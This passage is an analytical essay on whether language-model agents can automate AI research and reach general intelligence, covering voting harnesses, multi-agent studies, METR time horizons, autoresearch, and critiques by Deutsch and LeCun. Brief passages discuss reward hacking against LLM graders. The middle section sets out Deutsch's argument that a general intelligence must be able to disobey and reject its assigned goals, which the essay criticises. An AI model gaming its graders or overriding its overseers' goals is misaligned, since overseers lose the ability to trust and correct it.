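Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the method to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a system named MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a separate call for every move, to GPT-4.1 mini, a model that was small and cheap even then. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position.

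For each move, MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The mathematics of the voting shows why this was affordable. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The first answer to get *k* votes ahead is then right with probability

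1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At *p* = 99.9%, a lead of two votes results in about one error per million moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is only 35%. A lead of three reduces this to about one error per billion moves and raises the chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones.

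This depends on the errors being independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Still, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If the network gives the same wrong answer to a question more often than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. Copies of one network are likely to share some such mistakes.

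Suppose that in the 100-step project, the checker shares half of the errors and never notices them, but still catches nine in ten of the rest. The error rate per step then falls only to 0.55%, and the chance of success is 58% instead of 90%. Running the code is a better check than asking another copy for its opinion, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on the copies' judgment.

Checking each step can't fix a project that the lead divided up wrongly. If the initial plan is sound only 80% of the time, the project can succeed at most 80% of the time, even with perfect workers. In the arithmetic study from earlier, the lead might assign copies to measure how fast each model learns but forget to have any of them compare the models' final performance. Even if every copy did its job and passed every check, they would have answered the wrong question.

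MAKER avoided this problem because its designers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They did this to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. The million-step result is therefore good evidence that unreliable models can carry out a very long plan, but it isn't evidence that they can write one. In an early extension, agents also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on them. This worked well for multiplying large numbers, which is much easier than planning research.

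Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence about planning, from a test of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 39% on its own and 51% with the recursive harness. When the prompt also included hints on how to split the problems, it solved 66%. On the mathematics problems, letting the model choose its own split lowered the score from 26% to 6%, and the hints raised it to 32%. Choosing the split is evidently a separate skill, which this model had in some subjects and lacked in others. The skill may be learnable, since on another task GPT-5 made better first splits after seeing worked examples, even ones unrelated to the task.

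### One agent or many

A team of copies usually uses more computation than a single copy, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this by fixing the number of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team. In one, a planner divided the question into steps for a chain of workers. In another, two copies answered separately and then criticised each other. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that each required several linked facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born.

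The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, against 38.0% for the debaters and 37.6% for the chain of workers. The differences are small, and the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest) are old by now. But if splitting the work by itself made a system smarter, the teams should have been clearly ahead.

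Their theoretical explanation uses a result called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members send each other. Since the team derives *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

An agent with the whole context could always write itself the same messages the team would send and then continue as the team would, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high as the team's.

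The words "best possible" matter because real models use long contexts badly. They overlook things in the middle and get distracted by irrelevant text. The inequality then no longer guarantees the single agent an advantage, since helpers that each read a short, clean piece may extract more information than a single agent that reads everything poorly. Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would become competitive under these conditions, or when they use more computation in total.

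Other experiments support the suspicion that teams get credit for gains that come from extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the audit compared the team with several independent answers from the model, combined by a method such as majority vote. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Debate among five copies raised this to 71.5%, but a plain vote on the answers they gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself lowered accuracy.

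Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that copies with the same prompt can't add information by talking to each other. They need different evidence to do that, and even that may not be enough. When copies of an open-weight model each held part of the evidence, they did worse after debating than random guessing among the four possible answers.

This rules out the idea that a large enough organisation of copies will be intelligent just because it is large, so Kokotajlo's bureaucracies need a better justification than the number of calls they make. But the case for automating research with many copies can still hold if they only match a single agent at equal computing budgets, because a company that wants research done will pay for extra computation if it helps. Some research also requires reading more text than fits into one context, or waiting for results. A single agent can't read 11 million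 tokens at once, and it makes little sense to have it watch ten training runs one after another.

One copy with the full context is probably better for work that depends on seeing everything together, such as interpreting surprising results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found that teams of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, cost more than single agents at proposing experiments and were not clearly better overall. The best harness for research may therefore have far fewer layers than Kokotajlo's. Work by Kim and colleagues that Tran and Kiela discuss also suggests that teams help less as the underlying model improves. If so, an automated researcher might be one very good agent with a few assistants, and its success would depend heavily on how well that agent can learn the work.

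### Learning the subtasks

Reinforcement learning happens in an environment, which consists of a task, the files and tools the model starts with, and a grader that scores its attempt. An environment for AI research might contain a slow training script and reward the model for speeding it up without making the trained network worse. Developers can make many variations of this task and let the model practise on them thousands of times.

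Developers can't build a training environment for everything a researcher might need to do, so the case relies on transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks improves performance on others. The reason for training on diverse work is that many jobs require the same habits. Bug fixing, accounting and data analysis all reward an agent that reads error messages, tests its assumptions with little effort and notices when it is repeating steps without making progress. A model trained only to fix bugs might learn tricks that don't work on other tasks.

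Zhang and colleagues give a small example of transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger model using their recursive harness. The training tasks were unrelated to the tests, yet the small model's scores rose by a median of 28%. It had learned general skills such as looking at the input before splitting it. In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to find items in texts of 64,000 tokens, and it improved at harder versions of the task with a million tokens. Both experiments concern long documents, however, so the skills didn't have to transfer nearly as far as they would from fixing bugs to choosing a research programme.

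The harder problem is how to reward work that nobody can check. Experts can grade it, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Another language model can grade it cheaply, but then the model in training learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Kanke cites Ho and colleagues' finding that language models are strongly biased towards approval when they assess whether research proposals are sound. Training against such a grader would probably produce persuasive proposals, only some of which would be good.

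Waiting for the real outcome avoids the judge, but makes it hard to tell which decisions led to the final score. A good choice of question may produce results only after months and hundreds of later decisions, and even a bad question can lead to a useful accident.

AI research is better suited to training agents than most fields in one respect, because many of its projects produce a numerical score. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error on unseen text, and with a small model they can do so quickly. An automated historian would have no comparable measure to train on. Even so, the supply of training environments may be a bottleneck. OpenAI's own agents are still bad at building them, so for now people have to do much of that work.

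### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that models are learning to do longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate changes with the time the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

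METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A later estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), is a little slower, at 4.2 months per doubling for the version of METR's measure that requires 80% success.

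In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart at "at least 16 hours". Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take just under three and a half more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would get there in a little over a year. Kokotajlo expects systems that can finish month-long tasks to automate AI research, so his argument rests almost entirely on this trend.

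METR's own warnings mostly concern the top end of the chart. It calls measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A correction to its statistical model in March had already cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. These problems don't cast doubt on the earlier growth, since a 20% error is tiny next to a sixtyfold increase. But the argument depends on the trend continuing to tasks that take a month, well beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

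A success rate of 50% is also much too low for a step in a longer project. Suppose, as a rough model, that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. If it succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. To reach 99% per step, a harness would have to cut a month of research into some 700 pieces. It would also have to add checks, because even at 99% each, at least one of those pieces would almost certainly fail. A longer time horizon would allow fewer, larger pieces, and so leave fewer places where a bad split could ruin the project.

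The tasks also have a clear goal and a way to score the result, so a longer horizon is mainly evidence of progress on the middle stages of research.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that runs a small version of the whole research loop. An agent receives the code for training a small language model on a single graphics processor, and may change anything in one file, including the network's design, the learning algorithm and the number of examples per step. It makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures the error, in bits per byte, on text held back from training. If the error fell, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries something else. It can run up to twelve experiments an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night.

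A second file, which Karpathy left for people to edit, holds the instructions in plain English. Fortune (2026) reports that the file lists what the agent should do, what it must not change and when to stop. Janakiram MSV, an industry analyst, named the arrangement "the Karpathy Loop" and described its parts as a single file to edit, a single objective score and a fixed time limit.

According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent's changes also helped on a larger job. Karpathy's nanochat project trains a model to the level of OpenAI's old GPT-2 as quickly as possible, and the combined changes cut the time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People had already optimised that code heavily, but they had missed one of the problems the agent found, which was that part of the network lacked regularisation, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

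Some critics saw little new in this, according to Fortune. Programs that search automatically through training settings do predate language models, but they need somebody to list the settings in advance. An agent that edits code can try anything it can write. It can also read the results and guess why a change failed.

Autoresearch is real but modest research. Within its one file, the agent designs experiments, codes and runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. Karpathy chose the question, the score and the time limit, and those choices made the rest easy. The time limit also predictably favors changes that help early in training, even if the benefit doesn't last. In the imagined arithmetic study, training on easy sums first helped early on but made no difference by the end. The agent would keep that change after a five-minute test, and only a longer run like nanochat's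 would show that it didn't improve the final result.

The case for automation depends on extending this loop to bigger experiments and to questions that have no agreed score, such as whether a model's explanation of its reasoning is honest. Each of these experiments may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so the agent has to choose well instead of trying a hundred guesses. More computing power helps more obviously with the experiments than with the unscored questions.

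### From compute to ability

The readers who questioned Kokotajlo about Amp(GPT-7) wanted to know how extra computation would produce particular abilities. One reviewer of his post thought his examples described enormous inputs and left readers to assume the results would be equally enormous. He said that somebody with GPT-3's training budget could already have run a smaller version of the evolutionary search, with 1,600 bureaucracies making 10,000 calls each over 1,600 generations. Since nobody could say what that would achieve, he asked why 50,000 bureaucracies and 50,000 generations should achieve anything in particular.

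Kokotajlo replied that the real argument rested on measured trends. He said that models had steadily improved as they got larger, and that one could extrapolate this trend to a model the size of GPT-7. He admitted that he had left most of this out of the post.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability. The estimate rests partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and has wide error bars. One standard deviation takes an average exam candidate to roughly the 84th percentile. But Amp(GPT-7) would use about eleven factors of ten more compute than GPT-3 in training alone, and eleven standard deviations is far beyond any human who has ever sat an exam. The rule may be useful for the next model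 or two, but it can't describe GPT-7.

Reinforcement learning links computation to a skill more specifically. In OpenAI's published charts for its older models o1 and o3, about 10,000 times as much of this training raised scores on a mathematics contest from 26% to 88%. The improvement took a huge amount of computation, but the mechanism is clear, because the contest has right answers that the training can reward.

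This suggests an answer to the reader's question if we ask, as Kokotajlo proposed, whether training rewards each skill. Training does reward writing code, repairing crashed runs and speeding up training, and models have improved at all of them since he wrote. The objection is now much weaker for those skills. The reward for choosing a question or dividing up an unfamiliar project is weak or arrives very late, and a trend in exam scores doesn't make up for that. The evolutionary search in Amp(GPT-7) has the same problem, because it needs some way to tell which of 50,000 bureaucracies did the best research. Without a good score, 50,000 generations of selection would mostly produce bureaucracies that look good to the judge.

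The remaining premise, that better models speed up the development of still better ones, has to hold despite diminishing returns. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the pessimists' version as a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computation adds a "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. By that rule, our 100-step project would need ten times the computation to go from a 37% chance of success to 90%. A good check achieves the same improvement with far less computation, which is a reason to think that harnesses can delay diminishing returns, at least for work that can be checked.

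Optimists point to better algorithms. The same essay reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that human researchers at a single company make training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about twenty months without new hardware. Agents that took over this work would have to match that pace before they could speed up progress. Autoresearch's 11% saving on nanochat is a start, but it would take about twelve such savings, compounded, to equal one year of human progress at the rate Amodei estimates.

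## The case that a general intelligence must be able to disobey

The case for automation relies on training models to get high scores. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks nobody will reach AGI this way, because a general intelligence must be able to reject the goals that others set for it, including getting a high score.

In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch called the direction of language models "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI, though he said that they let him write perhaps twice as fast. He also expects them to speed up progress as printing and the internet did.

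Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012), he argued that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. He added that sixty years of work had brought nobody any closer to writing that program, and he blamed mistaken ideas about how people think.

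### From guesses to goals

Deutsch takes his account of thinking from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for faults in the guess. Popper denied that they derive theories from data. Commenters in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quote an example from the full version of "Creative Blocks". Every one of the thousands of dates Deutsch had seen began with 19, yet he expected the change to 20 because he understood how calendars work.

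Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argued that people have to guess even when they learn by imitation. Someone who watches a person cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it has to guess what the person is trying to do before copying it properly. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in, can help choose among existing guesses, but it can't supply a new one.

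His argument about AGI then goes roughly as follows.

1. People create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will require, so a thinker must be free to consider any idea and to reject any idea.
3. Goals are ideas too. People invent and revise them as they go, so a thinker must also be free to reject a goal.
4. A program that developers build to meet a specification can't reject its goal, and they improve it by narrowing what it considers.
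5. Better programs of this kind are therefore no closer to AGI.

Deutsch illustrated the need for unforeseeable ideas in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In 1900, nobody wondering how to generate enough electricity for the year 2000 would have thought that the answer involved uranium. A machine that could think only about the subjects that seemed relevant in 1900 would never have invented nuclear power.

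Deutsch uses chess to show how programs are narrowed. The possible continuations of a game form a tree far too big to search, and he says that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program to branches that probably lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could instead choose the most interesting move, invent a different game or refuse to play. Disobedience in this sense is an ability, and an AGI might rarely use it. Deutsch calls existing programs TOMs, for "Totally Obedient Moron", and wants a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

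Deutsch's argument fits chess engines much better than language models. His 2019 claim that all progress in AI had come from narrowing a program's possible "thoughts" was already a bold generalisation. Training on more text has since widened the range of topics models can discuss, and a chatbot can easily suggest ten new board games. Deutsch would probably say that none of this is new knowledge. When Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative", Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He may be right, but language models still don't share the narrowness of chess engines, so his argument has to rest on their goals.

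### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", an idea he developed in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A universal explainer can create and understand any explanation that anything else can, if it has enough time and memory. An AGI would be one too, so it might think faster than people but could never have thoughts beyond them in principle. People could use the same hardware to catch up.

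In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch contrasted explanation with biological evolution. Evolution can only improve a species in small steps, each of which has to produce an animal that can survive. It will never produce a defence against asteroids, because asteroids arrive millions of years apart and a slightly better defence doesn't help an animal in the meantime. An engineer can jump straight to a new design, and can reject a bad one, such as paper wings, by thinking about it instead of crashing a plane.

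Deutsch himself says that a brain, a chess engine and a language model have the same computing power in principle and differ only in their programs, so the universality of computers doesn't show that the program in human brains can reach every explanation. Its ability to do so is a further conjecture, and the best evidence for it is how much people have explained so far.

Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations is also what makes something a person, so a program with this ability would be a person whatever hardware it ran on. In his view, taking away its computer would be murder or false imprisonment, and making it work for its owners would be slavery. He told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, he would give AGIs full rights and raise them as members of society, much as people raise children.

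In his interview with Sana, Deutsch said that an AGI would own its computer and would rarely want to clone itself, since the clone would need a computer too and would compete with it for the same job. This reluctance would be a serious problem for a system that hands work to copies of itself. When asked about a billion minds as good as his own, Deutsch said that two "might be an advantage".

Deutsch's economic argument is weak, because identical workers can still do separate jobs. He also recognised in "Creative Blocks" that different experiences would make copies diverge. Ten copies that ran ten different experiments would soon know different things. His moral argument is much harder to dismiss. If he is right about personhood, any system that a company may freely copy, command and delete is either not an AGI or a slave.

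### Questioning a goal and refusing a task

Pinker accepted that a creative machine needs unlimited access to ideas, but asked why it would need freedom to choose its goals. Following David Hume, he treated a system's goals as separate from its intelligence, so a machine might search for a new cure with great ingenuity without having any other goal. Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a machine general, and that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient."

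When Pinker pressed him, Deutsch returned to the machine of 1900. He said it would have to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy, and to do that it would need values it could change. Without them, it would eventually reach a dead end.

This doesn't answer Pinker. Steam and solar energy are means of generating electricity, and a machine could give up on both while still trying to generate electricity. Deutsch has shown that a creative system must be able to revise its subgoals, but he needs the stronger claim that it must be able to revise the goal it started with.

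Research sometimes requires giving up the question it started with. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance they thought carried light, and physics advanced when people stopped asking the question. A system that could never doubt the ether would have been stuck, but one that did could report that there seemed to be no ether and ask what to do next. It would have criticised its goal without disobeying anyone. Refusal would become an issue only if its employer told it to carry on measuring.

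Deutsch argues from history for a closer link. He thinks our distant ancestors were already creative, but their cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that they became unable to want anything new. The result was hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress. If that is what happened, it shows that suppressing every new idea stops innovation, but not that innovators need to choose their own tasks. Deutsch also mentions that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crosswords. The codebreakers who supplied both were highly creative, even though the government had chosen their task.

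Deutsch's defenders could say that the codebreakers were still able to refuse, and that this ability is what matters. But it is hard to see how an ability nobody used helped break the codes. The most plausible version of Deutsch's claim is that the same mental flexibility produces both good ideas and the occasional refusal, so removing one would damage the other. That is a claim about how minds happen to work, so conceptual argument can't establish it.

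Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a related objection on his blog. A commenter thought that an aligned AGI, one whose goals fit human values, couldn't think every thought a human can, because alignment would restrict it. Häggström (2022) replied that it could, because that ability is part of what makes it an AGI. He also called Deutsch's point so weak that the rebuttal in his own 2016 book wasn't worth repeating. That is too dismissive, but he is right to separate what a mind can think from what it is willing to do, since a kind doctor can understand poisons without being willing to poison anyone.

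Disobedience would be a poor sign of general intelligence, because a simple machine with one fixed goal might ignore every order that conflicted with that goal. A person who is completely free to disobey may also decide to do as she is told.

### What selection by results can produce

Deutsch also objects to training itself. He attacks the idea that a mind's values are whatever experience has rewarded, in a passage quoted in the opening post of the LessWrong discussion. He thinks this input-output model suits most programming but is "hopeless for AGI". In 2019 he concluded that AGI developers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

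Humans are a counterexample. Evolution selected our ancestors by results, according to how many descendants they left, and they became creative. One of the LessWrong commenters makes this point and adds that nobody designed the process to produce intelligence. People also use contraception and join monasteries, so a process that selects by results can produce minds that reject the result it selected for.

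Deutsch agrees that evolution did this. He considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs and says that success would make it the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. He also worries that the programs might get stuck in a culture without progress, as he thinks our ancestors did. These are reasons not to try the experiment, but to rule out training on scores, he would need reasons to think the experiment can't work.

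His theory of why people became creative is even more awkward for him, because in it the pressure to imitate produced the ability to explain. He argues that evolution can't have been rewarding innovation, since there was almost none for most of prehistory. He thinks creativity evolved because it made people better at picking up complex behaviour from each other, which requires guessing what the behaviour is for. Developers also train language models to imitate people, by having the models predict what people write, and guessing what a writer means should help with that.

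Deutsch could reply that imitation doesn't always require explanation, since he notes that apes copy simple behaviour without understanding it. He also agreed when one of Sana's interviewers suggested that understanding let early humans learn from a few examples instead of many. A language model gets an enormous number of examples, so it may be able to rely on patterns where a child would have to understand. Whether it does depends on what happens inside the network, which we can't determine just from knowing that developers trained it on a score.

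The full "Creative Blocks" also argues that a program can't produce new explanations if its specification lists the acceptable ones. To write such a list for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, someone must already have thought of the explanations. One LessWrong commenter replied that the specification could be a test instead of a list, since a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data.

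The commenter is right about the logic, because an answer can pass a test even if the test's designer never thought of it, as routinely happens with programs that check mathematical proofs. But others in the discussion pointed out that random guessing would take far too long, and that calling creativity "search" explains about as little as calling sculpture a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. A hypothesis can also fit all the existing data without explaining any of it. It is more useful to ask whether a trained system makes good guesses often enough, which can't be determined from Deutsch's argument about specifications.

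Deutsch thinks programmers may be only one idea away from AGI. He reasons that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, so the difference must fit into the small part of human DNA that chimpanzees don't share. A LessWrong commenter objected that intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees already have three. The fourth could be small but useless without the others, and nobody has yet built a machine with everything a chimpanzee has.

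### Knowing an AGI without an exam

Deutsch doesn't think anyone can test for disobedience. He imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and gives extra credit to pupils who skip the exam. A pupil who skips it to get the credit is doing what the school wants. Developers would have the same problem if they rewarded a model for refusing instructions, because they would have trained it to refuse.

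He rejects the Turing test as a guide for a different reason. The test needs a judge who can think, so nobody can automate it, and a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer isn't necessarily any closer to thinking. When Sana asked what would be a sign of AGI, he said it would be a book or paper, rather than something in the machine, that explained what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it.

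This makes his criterion hard to use, because nobody can apply it to GPT-6 Astra and get an answer that both sides have to accept. It is also in tension with his confidence about language models. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, but he told The Spectator that existing language models are not the way to achieve AGI. Even if he called this a conjecture, open to criticism like any other, a claim about what models can't do would still need some possible result that would count against it.

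Some of his allies don't offer one. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the hope that a larger language model will become a mind to the old belief in spontaneous generation, the idea that living things could arise from dead matter. Its author says that scaling improves pattern recognition but doesn't create "explanatory universality". Biologists gave up on spontaneous generation because of experiments, so to support the comparison, the author would need to name a result that pattern recognition could never produce.

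Sam Altman suggested a possible test of this kind to Deutsch. Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* reports that Altman was on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025 when Deutsch joined by video. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would unite quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes Altman's conditions that GPT-8 would really have solved the problem and could explain how it did so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen this one. Its answer would still look like ordinary language-model output.

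Deutsch agreed, though the three reports paraphrase his answer and differ on how strongly he agreed. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* says he would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence. Windows Central calls it a "definitive test", and Telecomlive says only that such a model "could be considered" as smart as a human.

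On the most cautious reading, Deutsch conceded that he would have good reason to call a language model a general intelligence if it met *all* of Altman's conditions. If developers got such a model by scaling up today's methods, he would have to give up his claim that improving programs of this kind leads away from AGI. He didn't say that solving quantum gravity without the story would be enough, or that GPT-8 was likely to produce either the solution or the story. Nor did he make solving quantum gravity a requirement for general intelligence, which no human has yet met.

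The concession is partly consistent with Deutsch's earlier position. In 2019 he already agreed with Turing that people would know an AGI when they saw one, but denied that this would help anyone to build it. The story matters to him because human thinking, in his words quoted by The Decoder, is "primarily about choosing motivations", and a story can show why someone chose a problem.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. That would be a good objection under most definitions of AGI. Deutsch can answer that creating explanations is a single universal ability, so a system that can do it in physics could learn to do it in any field. This answer depends on his conjecture about universal explainers.

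The story is the weakest part of the test. A model that has read hundreds of scientific memoirs could invent a convincing account of its long struggle with quantum gravity. With an agent, someone could check the story against the harness's records of its instructions, notes and failed attempts. If it had been instructed to solve quantum gravity, it wouldn't have chosen the problem. But many doctoral students work on problems their supervisors chose, and nobody doubts that they are general intelligences.

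## The case that it lacks lasting learning, reliability and a grasp of the physical world

Deutsch objects to the whole idea of training a mind towards a goal. Several prominent AI researchers have narrower complaints about things language models can't do.

Someone can accept many of these complaints and still expect AGI soon, as Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, does. In an April 2026 interview, he listed continual learning (going on learning after training ends), memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Yet his forecast kept moving closer. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said around 2030 or sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. He still defines AGI as a system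 with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, but he expects researchers to fill the gaps in two or three years. He has also admitted to using some urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously, so the exact dates deserve a little less weight.

### Driving, robots and world models

Yann LeCun, who invented much of the technology behind modern image recognition, doesn't think anyone can fix language models this way. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a start-up called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI builds "world models", which predict how a physical situation will change and how the system's own actions would affect it. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of picking up a glass before moving.

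LeCun's argument starts from the fact that a language model picks the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so it can give every possible token a probability. Nobody can list every possible next second of a video. Most of what a street camera records, such as the exact movement of the leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant, while something important, such as a ball rolling into the road, may occupy only a few pixels. According to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October that next-word prediction does very well at coding and mathematics but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. In July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He thinks people overrate the models because fluent language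 impresses them, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart".

In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself wherever a person could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, and no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV (2026) quotes one user who responded that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another who responded that self-driving cars already carry paying customers.

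The first response supports LeCun's argument more than it weakens it. Seventeen years is about 100,000 waking hours, and he was comparing the teenager with companies that have billions of hours of driving data. If 20 hours of practice are enough because of her earlier experience, then that experience taught her something the cars haven't learned from far more data. The second response is a better objection, because Level 5 is a very demanding standard and a car that can only drive in certain cities still has a useful physical skill.

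LeCun also calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in as much raw data as the largest language models, as CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”...* reports. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text at about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

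The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the child needs all that data. One moment of vision looks almost exactly like the next, and children who are blind from birth still learn about objects and causes. The comparison also applies best to models that learn only from text. The system we are considering would train on images and video too, so the dispute becomes whether its kind of network can learn much from them, and counting bytes can't settle that.

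Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has a different explanation for the shortage of useful robots. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that people can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice. If so, the hardware is good enough, and the robots lack a program that learns as quickly as the human operator.

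### How much data a skill takes

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 100,000 times as much as the person at 20 trillion tokens, and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

Patel counts words, whereas LeCun counts visual data when he says that a four-year-old has already taken in as much data as the models, so the two claims need not conflict. Patel's count is more useful for office work and research, although people also draw on what they have seen and handled to understand words.

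Teaching a model a professional skill also takes a lot of data. Patel says hundreds of experts write example answers, marking schemes and explanations for each skill. During reinforcement learning, the model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

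Optimists answer that slow learning during training is acceptable, because developers train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. They think it matters more how quickly the finished model learns *within* a session. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people, which is good evidence that learning within a session has improved.

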